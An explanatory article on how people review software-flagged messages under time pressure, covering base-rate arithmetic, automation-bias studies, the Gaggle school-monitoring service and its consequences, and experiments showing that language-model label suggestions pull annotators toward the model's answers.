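# Human review of machine-flagged messages under time pressure

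## How a flagged message reaches a reviewer, and how to tell whether it was checked

In human review of machine-flagged messages, software scans messages, posts or chats for signs of danger or rule-breaking, and a person then decides whether each flag should stand. Schools, social media companies, banks, immigration offices, armies and police forces all use some version of this process. They combine software with human review because there is far more text than people could read, and the software makes too many mistakes for most institutions to act on its output alone. A reviewer who reads the message and its context can stop a wrong flag before someone loses a visa or has the police at their door. But the review may add little beyond formal approval if the reviewer has only a few seconds and sees the software's verdict before the message.

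### From message to list

A student using a school account might message a friend, "I'll kill him if he eats my lunch again." The first step is collection, in which someone obtains the text through an account the school manages, a feed from a platform, an intercept or a public page. Software then gives the text a score, usually a number for how closely it resembles the threatening messages in the software's training data. Simpler systems instead look for words on a list, such as "kill". Any message that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen gets a flag, or alert, marking it as possibly dangerous or against the rules.

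The flag waits in a queue for a reviewer, who may be an analyst, moderator, officer or contractor, and who decides whether to uphold it. That decision depends a good deal on what the screen shows. In a label-first design, the category ("threat of violence") and the score appear before or beside the text, so the reviewer knows the machine's classification before judging the message. Some screens show only the sentence with the alarming word highlighted, while others show the whole conversation, which may reveal that an apparent threat was aimed at a little brother who took the sender's lunch. A quota, a deadline or the length of the queue sets the review-time budget, the time available for one flag.

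Then the reviewer confirms the flag, rejects it or passes it to someone more senior. Confirmation usually puts a name in a record, such as a report to a head teacher, a log of removed posts or a file for an immigration officer. People who use the record later may see only the entry and a note that an analyst reviewed it, so they can't tell whether the review took two minutes or two seconds.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between monitoring and intervention, both of which a reviewer needs. Monitoring is the ability to notice cues that something is wrong. Intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the system. Where these are missing, the review is nominal, meaning that a person signs the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. Courts and regulators have their own tests for whether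 a review is nominal.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose software scans 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats, a base rate of one in 10,000. The software catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. The review queue then holds 10,089 flagged messages, of which 90 are threats and 9,999 are harmless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 0.9%.

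Clearing that queue takes about 42 hours at 15 seconds a flag and about 336 hours at two minutes a flag. If the million messages are one day's traffic, the work needs six people on eight-hour shifts at the faster pace and 42 at the slower one.

In this example, harmless messages outnumber threats so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones, though nothing is wrong with the software. On a pool where one message in 100 is a threat, the same software produces 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, a precision of 48%. A vendor's precision figure therefore depends on the population used to measure it.

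People tend to leave out the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an example for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, two attempted intrusions that touch ten records each, and a single security officer to answer the alarms. Even if the software caught every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Axelsson's figures are assumptions about logs, but the same equation applies to messages.

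Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. If the software flagged only one in 1,000 harmless messages and still caught 90 threats, precision would rise to about 8%. But it would probably catch fewer than 90, because a stricter threshold also lets more real threats through.

Review improves these numbers, but less than one might expect. Very good reviewers, who confirm 95% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the wrong ones, would put about 86 real threats and 500 harmless messages on the list. Roughly six in seven entries would still be wrong, even though a person had carefully checked every one.

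Axelsson believed, but did not test, that low precision would quickly "teach" the officer to ignore alarms altogether. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) sets out the terms from automation research for two errors a reviewer may slide into. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, and disuse is relying on it too little, which false alarms often cause.

### What an acceptance rate can prove

Outsiders who want to know whether reviewers are really checking usually get only the acceptance rate, the share of all flags that reviewers confirm. A rate of 95% doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are approving flags without checking them, because if 95% of the flags are correct, a perfect reviewer accepts 95%.

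The critic wants the catch rate, the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject. It can't be calculated from the acceptance rate alone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flags are right and reviewers accept 950. Here are three ways they could have reached that total.

| How reviewers chose the 50 flags they rejected | Correct flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They found wrong ones | 900 | 50 | 50% |
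| They rejected at random | 855 | 95 | 5% |
| They rejected only correct ones | 850 | 100 | 0% |

An outsider who knows the precision of the flags can use the acceptance rate to work out the most wrong flags reviewers could have caught. If 900 of 1,000 flags are right and reviewers accept 950, they have accepted at least 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so their catch rate cannot exceed 50%. The same 95% acceptance rate would be much worse in the million-message example, because reviewers would have confirmed at least 9,495 of the 9,999 wrong flags. But the precision figure often comes from the reviewers' own decisions. If an operator counts every confirmed flag as correct, precision will equal the acceptance rate, whatever the reviewers did.

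The catch rate isn't enough by itself either. A reviewer who rejects every flag in the million-message queue without reading the messages has a catch rate of 100% and is correct about 99% of the time, but dismisses all 90 real threats. The catch rate has to be read alongside the share of correct flags that reviewers confirm.

Signal detection theory turns this pair into two quantities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the formulas. Let H be the share of correct flags that a reviewer confirms and F the share of wrong flags they confirm, which is one minus the catch rate. Z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell correct flags from wrong ones, is Z(H) − Z(F). The criterion, how much evidence the reviewer demands before confirming, is −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], and a lower value means they demand less evidence.

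A reviewer who confirms 95% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones is about as good at telling them apart as one who confirms 80% and 20%. Their sensitivities are about 1.65 and 1.68. Their criteria are −0.82 and 0, which means the first reviewer is more willing to confirm a flag. As a result, the first reviewer confirms two and a half times as many wrong flags against innocent people. In the queue of 1,000 flags, 900 of which are correct, this reviewer accepts 905, so their acceptance rate looks right.

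A machine's verdict can shift a reviewer's criterion without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller found this in a word-puzzle task, where overall accuracy also stayed level. Knowing the machine's weaknesses may protect people from this shift to some degree. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task in which participants who did not know how often the software gave false alarms drifted towards its response bias, while those who did know stayed roughly where they were.

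### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, gave the best-known account of why people go along with machines. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction. In message review, confirming the threat about the lunch is a commission error, and missing the ten real threats that scored below the threshold, which nobody opened, is an omission error.

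*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

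The aid improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, so removing it would have made things worse. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for watching tended to make more errors.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Students whose training explained these errors and how to prevent them followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Institutions that add a second signature or a reminder banner to their review screens are relying on measures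 that made no difference among these students in a simulator.

The students in the simulator may have followed the wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked, saw the conflict and sided with the computer. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario, so they had no gauges to check. It said that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and it stated how reliable each source was. Asked which engine they would shut down, the students on average showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. Versions with a car and a nuclear plant gave the same result. She concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to check.

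If that carries over to message review, reviewers need time and a reason to open the conversation, rather than lectures about trusting computers too much. It may carry over only partly, because the gauges gave a plain reading that contradicted the computer, while a message has to be interpreted, and a red label changes how "I'll kill him" reads. In the car and nuclear scenarios, when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, students leaned towards action. In the nuclear version, this tendency was strongest when inaction might endanger the public, even if the source that raised the alarm was the less reliable one. A reviewer who fears being the person who dismissed a real threat is in much the same position.

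People who do look at the evidence can still be affected by anchoring, in which the first answer they see pulls their own answer toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in the 1970s with numerical guesses, which were higher after people had seen a high number and lower after a low one. A person may consider the evidence conscientiously, but from a starting point that someone else chose. Order can also affect where people look. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts an experiment in which researchers ran fingerprints through a police-style database and shuffled the ranked results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was in the position where the best match should have been.

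Later work has qualified the 1990s findings. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias together with research on complacency, the slackening of attention to a machine that usually works. Others had treated the two as separate subjects. They proposed a single model based on attention, and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Message reviewers may still be prone to automation bias even though they have only one task, since a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found it in people with a single task too.

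Mosier and Skitka used one term for both following wrong advice and errors when advice is missing. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses "automation bias" only for the first and counts the second as complacency. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, adds that some of the causes lie with the organisation that deploys the software, which also sets the quota.

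### Measuring whether anyone checked

Time per item is the easiest evidence to get, since most review software can log it. A very short time can show that nobody read the conversation, but a long time shows only that the window was open. At four words a second, a reviewer needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word message, without reading the messages before and after it. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of about 15 seconds could come from a reviewer who spends three seconds on each of nine flags and two minutes on the tenth. That reviewer may have triaged sensibly or may not have read the first nine messages.

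To measure the catch rate, a supervisor can slip flagged messages known to be harmless into the queue and count how many of those flags the reviewers reject. A hundred such messages are enough to estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points. The test should also include known threats, to expose any reviewer who rejects every flag. A refinement, based on the shuffled fingerprints, is to attach the label at random, so that the same message reaches some reviewers with a high score and others with a low one. Any difference in their decisions then comes from the label.

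Blind re-review suits real decisions, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A second person judges a sample of the same messages without seeing the score, the category or the first reviewer's decision. In an ordinary second check, which survey-coding researchers call dependent verification, the checker sees the earlier answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) borrows their explanation of its weakness, which is that people save effort by accepting the suggestion on the screen. The sample should include messages that the software never flagged, or the second reviewer will know that every message was under suspicion. Two blind reviewers will also disagree on some messages, and an auditor needs to know how often this happens before treating a disagreement with the first reviewer as a mistake.

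These checks are harder when threats are rare. A random sample of 200 flags from the million-message queue would contain about two real threats, too few to show whether reviewers are wrongly dismissing them. An auditor would have to read about 99,000 unflagged messages to find one missed threat.

The remaining source of evidence is what happens after the decision. An interview may show that a message described a real plan or was a joke, a moderator may restore a post on appeal, or a bank may unfreeze an account. These outcomes are useful because the reviewer did not produce them, but they are available for only some decisions. People can appeal only if somebody tells them about the decision, and a rejected flag produces no further evidence unless something terrible follows. Some outcomes are also not independent of the flag. If an officer detains a person because of a list, and the agency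 then counts the detention as proof that the entry was right, it is using a result of the machine's guess to confirm that guess.

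## School monitoring companies and the reviewers who clear 300 flags an hour

Gaggle, an Illinois company, monitors the school accounts of about six million American students for signs of suicide, violence and abuse. Outsiders can study both its reviewers' work and the resulting alerts, which is rare, because former reviewers have told reporters how fast they had to work and a Kansas school district has released its own assessments of the alerts it received.

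### From a student's account to a principal's phone

A district that buys Gaggle's service gives the company access to its students' school accounts on Google, Microsoft or Canvas, a coursework platform. In a letter to three US senators who had asked about the process, Gaggle (2021) said its software scans emails, documents, calendar entries and chats using keywords and machine-learning models. The scan runs around the clock and covers students who log in to a school account on their own laptop, Bryan and Lurye (2025) reported in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

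BuzzFeed News, in *Revealed*, reported that the keyword list included "kill myself" and "heroin" but also "drunk", "gay" and "lesbian". In 17 districts whose documents the outlet obtained, profanity and similar words accounted for about 80% of flags in one school year.

According to the letter, a first reviewer reads the flagged item and the text around it and decides whether the software made a mistake. Anything that looks like a threat or a mental health problem goes to a second reviewer, who reads it more carefully and rates its urgency. Gaggle emails the school's emergency contacts if the item is worrying but not urgent, and phones them if someone seems to be in immediate danger. It asks the police for a welfare check only if three attempts to reach the contacts fail and a child's life appears to be at risk. So the school usually decides whether to tell the police about a message.

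The letter called the reviewers "highly trained" but did not disclose that low-paid contractors did the first reading, as Keierleber (2022) pointed out in *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, published by the education news outlet The 74. Gaggle used as many as 600 contractors at a time, and only about two dozen moderators were employees with benefits and several weeks of training.

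### Twelve seconds

Keierleber interviewed eight former moderators. They described pressure to review 300 incidents an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and the contractors among them earned about $10 an hour. Someone reading four words a second can read 48 words in 12 seconds, with no time left to think about them. Megan Waskiewicz, who did the job for about a year, sometimes worked from the bleachers while one of her children played basketball. She admitted to "half-assing it" because the work was just "click, click, click, click" and the pay was poor.

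None of the contractors had worked in school safety, security or mental health before. They got the job without an interview, and they described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz.

Most of what the moderators read was harmless. Conor Scott, who moderated while he was at college, said that "99% of the time" the software had flagged things like pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Others recalled a stream of spam and papers on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. If Scott's estimate is about right, a moderator clearing 300 flags an hour would see a real concern about once every 20 minutes.

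One moderator, who spoke anonymously, was relieved to see mundane chatter because it raised his hourly count and might let him spend longer on the messages that needed it. Someone who clears 290 items at eight seconds each has a little over two minutes for each of the other ten. But the moderator has to recognise those ten in eight seconds, and this one said he still didn't have enough time for long, sensitive conversations between students.

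The eight reviewers who chose to talk to a reporter may well be unhappier than the hundreds who did not. But Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's founder and chief executive, did not deny the pace and defended it. "Some people are not fast decision-makers," he told Keierleber, suggesting they might not be right for the job. He also said that using contractors kept the service affordable for school districts with very limited budgets.

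Reading each flag for two minutes instead of 12 seconds would have cost roughly 75 cents more per student per year, when Gaggle typically charged a little under $6. Gaggle's company wiki said in 2017 that moderators reviewed over a million blocked communications a month, according to BuzzFeed News. At $10 an hour, reading a million items a month costs about $33,000 at 12 seconds each and about $333,000 at two minutes each. The estimate divides the difference among the 4.8 million students whom Gaggle monitored soon afterwards. The real saving to districts could be a good deal higher, because the number of flags has probably grown since then and wages aren't the only cost.

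### What happens to a doubt

Paget Hetherington, a Gaggle spokeswoman, told Keierleber that contractors were only "the very, very first pass". She said the work didn't really need training, because an item gets passed on "if there's any possible doubt". Gaggle's incident rubric has a similar instruction for the whole company, to err on the side of caution when uncertain.

There is a good case for this rule, because missing a suicide note is far worse than sending a school a needless email, and the second reviewer is supposed to have more time. It is hard to say how much more. Gaggle told the senators that it had alerted schools more than 235,000 times in the past year. Two dozen full-time employees would have had about 12 minutes for each alert. But they also had to read everything they decided not to send, and if they rejected nine items in ten, they would have had little more than a minute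 for each item.

But the rule gives a contractor with a quota a reason to escalate difficult messages. Reading for another minute uses up the time allowed for five more items, while escalating takes a click and is always defensible. The rule lowers the reviewer's threshold for escalating without making them any better at telling a threat from a joke. The message goes, still unresolved, to an employee and then perhaps to a principal, who receives an alert that two people have apparently checked.

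Unlike the two reviewers, the principal can talk to the student, so leaving the last judgment to the school makes some sense. But it means the student gets called out of class to explain a message that a reviewer with more time might have understood.

Molly McElligott, an employee on Gaggle's safety team for five months in 2021, said managers judged moderators against the managers' own opinions of what was concerning. When she raised a possibly inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult, someone told her she was being overdramatic.

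Reviewers' decisions also affect future flags. Gaggle told the senators that it trained its models on sets of about 45 million items that its safety team had labelled as concerning or not relevant, and tested them on another 25 million labelled items. If a hurried reviewer's escalation counts as "concerning" in that data, the software will learn to flag more messages like it. The test would not expose the problem if hurried reviewers had labelled the test items too.

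### Lives saved

Despite her criticism, McElligott remembered finding a student's suicide note and said that being able to help "made me feel like the day was worth it". Susan Enfield, then superintendent of Highline Public Schools near Seattle, told Keierleber that Gaggle had spotted a suicide note early one morning in time for her staff to act. In its letter to the senators, Gaggle described a Friday evening when Keene High School's principal and assistant principal and the chief of police raced to the school to find a paper record of a student's home contacts. They reached her mother, who found the girl about to swallow a bottle of pills.

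Gaggle chose some of these stories, and Enfield was one of its references, but the accounts are specific and there's no particular reason to doubt them. The company's totals are much weaker evidence. It claimed to have saved 722 lives in the 2018–19 school year. When BuzzFeed News asked how it knew, Gaggle said it had flagged 52,000 references to suicide and self-harm and immediately phoned schools about 6,000 of them. It counted 722 as lives saved because either the district had reported saving a life or the student had written a definite plan with a means, a time and a place. So the total can include students who would never have carried out the plan and students who were already getting help. In several of the email chains BuzzFeed News read, the school already knew the student was struggling.

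### What schools made of the alerts

The school board in Lawrence, Kansas, signed a three-year contract with Gaggle in August 2023. The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) describes district records that student journalists later obtained. Between November 2023 and September 2024, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents. Officials classified around 800 of them as non-issues and reported 18 to the police. In the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed data from a records request and found that more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

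One student had to explain an email to her grandmother in which she wrote "I wanted to kill" about a fly. Administrators questioned another who had written that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. Officials also called in students from a photography class over suspected nudity. The system had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so students had to use backup copies to show that nothing was wrong with the pictures. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

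The human reviewers in these cases seem to be among those who dismiss most of what they see. If about one flag in 100 was a real concern when it reached the contractors, as Scott thought, and about one alert in three was by the time it reached the Lawrence officials, then the reviewers must have rejected at least 98% of the wrong flags. The comparison is loose, because Scott was giving an impression of an earlier period, and some of the Lawrence alerts that officials did not dismiss led only to a reprimand for bad language. A more worrying possibility is that the reviewers also dismissed real threats. Even if they had dismissed half of them, the Lawrence figures would not show it, because the district only had records of what Gaggle sent.

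Bryan and Lurye found a similar mixture in Vancouver, Washington, where alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district, in one year. Many of the alerts were serious. Others concerned an essay on consent, or a short story with a mildly violent scene that got its author called to the principal's office. One counsellor reported receiving three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Another welcomed even the milder alerts as a chance to meet students she didn't know.

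A mistaken alert can do harm even when a kind adult receives it. At least six Vancouver students may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

### The Tennessee arrest

In August 2023, a 13-year-old at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When a friend asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The message set off Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, and police arrested her that morning.

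Lurye reports the family's account of what followed. Officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl, who spent the night in a cell, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her parents sued the school system.

Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed they weren't a threat, and she blamed the technology for "picking up random words". Lurye does not report what Gaggle's reviewers saw or how long they spent on the message. Under the any-doubt rule, a contractor who saw only that sentence would have been right to pass it on. Tennessee had also just passed a law requiring anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to tell the police immediately, which left little room to consider tone.

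Patterson told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle as intended, and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". That may accurately describe the company's intentions. But passing along every doubtful message is safe only if someone later is free to dismiss it, and a school working under a zero-tolerance law has much less of that freedom than Gaggle's design relies on.

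Elsewhere, the response to alerts has depended on local practice. Safety officers in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric examination, about one for every seven alerts. *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) reports that a student in Marana, Arizona, typed a joke about shooting up the school in a draft email about a bad grade, then deleted it. Less than an hour later, a principal phoned his mother. The student had read the joke aloud to her and never sent it, but the school suspended him, and the family's lawsuit is before a state court. Marana uses Gaggle alongside two other monitoring products, GoGuardian and Securly, so Gaggle's reviewers may not have been involved.

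### The Lawrence lawsuit and the missing evaluation

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a board vote, and its lawyers argued that the switch should end the case.

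Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in the spring of 2026. She found that the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the behaviour the students were challenging, and she let the constitutional claims against it continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case. One of the administrators had questioned students about their photographs, and Bloomberg Law's *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit* reports that she thought the students could not show this was clearly unlawful.

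That summer she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal costs for its handling of the students' requests for records about the software change. A jury trial is set for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The case is about whether the district may search these accounts at all, so a verdict may not settle how carefully a reviewer has to read what the search turns up.

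There is no sign that Gaggle has dropped its performance targets. In an undated job advertisement for contract moderators, the company asks them to process content "correctly and efficiently", as measured by metrics it regularly shows them, but gives no hourly figure. It also asks for experience in education, crisis management or a related field, which would be an improvement on the backgrounds that Keierleber's moderators described.

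In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from school monitoring. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it measurably reduced suicide or violence. In *Beyond the Classroom*, Cai (2026) still described the company's figures as self-reported and unverifiable.

Gaggle told the senators that supervisors regularly review alerts, which should help them notice reviewers who escalate too much. To find out what reviewers wrongly dismiss when they spend 12 seconds on each flag, supervisors would also need to re-read a sample of dismissed flags. Gaggle told the senators that it purges data showing no threat of harm after 30 days, so supervisors would have to check the sample before then.

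## Experiments that show people the machine's label before they judge a text

Gaggle's reviewers see a student's message only after the software has flagged it, so the company's records can't show how they would have judged it without the flag. An experiment can test this by giving one group of people a text with the machine's label and another group the same text without it. Most of the experiments below come from research on annotation, which means sorting texts into categories so that researchers can count them or train software on them. The annotators mostly look for themes and opinions rather than threats, but like flag reviewers, they read a short text, see the machine's label, and decide whether they agree.

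### Suggested tags

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. The main texts were 200 excerpts of roughly 100 words each from group conversations in New York about vaccines and getting help during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the excerpts, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Unmet community needs", and the online workers could choose as many as seemed to fit.

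Five people read each excerpt in each of the four versions of the task. In the control version, they saw only the text and the list of possible labels. In the second, the words "Suggested tags:" appeared under the text, followed by the labels that GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, had picked for it. The third used the words "Suggested tags from AI:" instead. In the fourth, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices among the possible answers.

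The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the human readers had also chosen.

| Readers who chose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, suggestions hidden | Share of GPT-4's labels, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All five readers were most likely to agree with GPT-4's choices when the interface had highlighted them.

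The jump from 40% to more than 80% is in majority decisions, which exaggerate shifts in individuals. If every suggestion were equally easy to accept and the five readers decided independently, each reader would only have to go from choosing about 45% of GPT-4's labels to about 70%. That smaller shift is the better guide for a queue in which one contractor decides alone. Even with the highlighting, 62% of the suggested labels had at least one of the five readers who didn't choose them.

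Readers spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question asking them to rate the suggestions. Readers with suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did about equally well on test questions whose answers were nearly undisputed. Since they did no worse, there is little sign that they had stopped reading. Unlike Skitka's students, who mostly went wrong by not checking their gauges, these readers seem to have looked at the text and still moved towards the machine's answer.

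The change was large enough to alter what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. The majority found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when GPT-4's list was on the screen. The label went from the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination to a tie for second place.

### A better score for the same answers

Researchers usually test a model by comparing its labels with an answer key made by people. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. They compared the same model labels with different keys. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against a key from readers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against a key from readers who had seen its suggestions as a list. The score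 for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when readers had seen its suggestions.

Suppose software marks 100 messages as threatening, and people who read the same messages without seeing its marks also mark 100, of which 47 are the same. Scored against the people's marks, the software has an F1 of 0.47. If the people see the software's marks first, and as a result accept 32 more of them and drop 32 of their own, the two lists share 79 messages and the score rises to 0.79, but the software is no better at finding threats. A company could publish the second score in good faith, because a person decided every entry in the answer key.

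The second key may have been the better one, because anyone choosing among 20 labels will overlook some, and suggestions could remind them. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, which suggests that the models interpreted some labels differently than people did. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4 scored 0.20 against unaided readers and 0.76 against readers who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues think that people may have adopted the model's interpretation of that label. The experiment can't establish who was right, because its only answer keys were people's opinions.

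Agreement between reviewers is also less reassuring when they have all seen the same label. Managers and researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. *Bias in the Loop* points out that studies praising machine suggestions have often relied on it, and cites earlier work in which annotators who started from machine suggestions made more systematic mistakes than those who started from scratch. Unaided people make mistakes in different places, so a second reader may catch the first one's. Two people who have read "threat of violence" above a message are more likely to make the same mistake.

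*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), an experiment on hate speech, reported that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators. After labeling items with hints, the same people labeled 500 new items without them. Agreement was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, measured by kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That result only partly answers the worry. The annotators could have agreed with each other equally often in both rounds while choosing different labels, and those who had already worked with the hints may have picked up the model's labeling patterns. The hints also came as explanations and as labels for separate parts of an item, such as its text. It is easier to disagree with a label for one part than with one label for the whole item, so hints of this kind may be safer.

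### Students who corrected the machine

Before chatbots made label suggestions easy to produce, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They asked 21 social science students to sort German tweets by whether they supported the government's pandemic measures, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. Seven students worked without help. Seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that four experts had labelled. The other seven saw suggestions from the same model, which also learned from each student's decisions as they worked.

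Students accepted between 68% and 73% of the suggestions, and the rate stayed level from the first 100 tweets to the second, so they don't seem to have grown complacent. In the group with the fixed model, they changed 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated". One easy correction was a tweet reporting that Naomi Campbell had travelled in a protective suit. The word "measures" in the tweet probably caused the software's error, much as "kill" in an essay causes errors in a school monitoring system. Students also corrected the software on harder questions, such as whether someone complaining about a colleague who came to work with flu symptoms was supporting the rules.

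Nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted, because the experts had not labelled the new tweets. The model had been right about 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets left out of its training. Careful students would therefore accept roughly 70% of its suggestions, but careless students could produce the same rate.

The researchers mixed in 60 tweets with known answers. On these, students were right 71% of the time without help, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the updating model. Agreement among students rose from a kappa of 0.48 without help to 0.78 with the fixed model. The known tweets came from the 200 on which the model had trained, so 97% of the fixed model's suggestions for them were correct. The results are good evidence that novices benefit from suggestions that are nearly always right. However, a student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model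 without reading the tweets would have scored 97%, six points above the average for students who had that model.

One student who worked with the updating model spent less than a second on each tweet on average, while all the others took at least seven seconds, and accepted almost all of the model's suggestions. The researchers removed this student's work from the dataset. A company with a similar test might have rated the student its best reviewer, since 94% of the updating model's suggestions for the known tweets were right.

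Good suggestions can also correct people's own prejudices. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese platform for local businesses. Some saw advice that the researchers said came from AI but had prepared from the judgments of real moderators. People without advice tended to favour the more powerful side in several kinds of dispute. The advice weakened four of these biases and removed another, but it strengthened one and introduced a new one. Advice from experienced moderators should be better than most software's, so this is probably close to the best case.

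### Four policy experts

Beck and colleagues list earlier studies that found no measurable bias from suggestions among expert annotators, on tasks such as labelling parts of speech and finding medical terms. Those tasks mostly have right answers that an expert knows. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, gave four international policy experts the more open-ended task of finding the topics in hour-long interviews about AI policy in India.

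In the first stage, two experts drew up topic lists unaided, while the other two started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had generated. The unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into 27. The aided experts found 14 and 12, nearly all from GPT-4's list, and merged them into 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. All four experts then negotiated a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed completely. One of these, "Policing & Surveillance", covered only about 6% of the text, but the experts insisted on keeping it.

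So a machine's list can influence what people look for as well as how they judge what they see. A reviewer who opens a message marked "profanity" will probably check whether it is profane, and may not notice that the writer is describing abuse at home.

In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Average agreement between expert and model (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The model's apparent precision also rose, from 44% to 71%, because it was scored against the labels of experts who had seen its suggestions. The experts with suggestions at first found GPT-4's labels too general but grew more comfortable with them over time.

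Unlike the online workers, the experts also got much faster. Their average speed, excluding one expert who was interrupted, rose from 96 words a minute to 225, and one expert went from 87 to 330. Someone reading at four words a second covers 240 words a minute, so an expert working at 225 had very little time left to compare each paragraph with 20 possible topics.

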